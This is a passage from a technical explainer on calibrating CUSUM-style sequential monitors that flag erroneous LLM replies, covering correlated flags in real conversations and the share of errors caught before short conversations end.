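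Flags in real conversations also aren't independent. Yao Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that a user's messages and a model's replies depend on what came before, so a monitor should look for a change in how scores behave given that history. An unusual but legitimate topic could trigger several flags in a row and push a CUSUM over its threshold. The operator should therefore replay real, error-free conversations in their original order and count the alarms, since shuffling the turns would break up these clusters.

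The average delay can be misleading when conversations are short, because it is calculated as if every conversation continued until the alarm. If an error begins at turn 16 of a 20-turn conversation, the monitor has only five wrong replies to work with. The CUSUM with a threshold of 8 would catch 46% of such errors before the conversation ended. The operator should also measure the share of errors caught in time, using conversations of realistic length with errors that begin at different turns. If that share is too low, the operator can lower the threshold and accept more false alarms, use a better checker, or review finished conversations for errors that began too late to interrupt.
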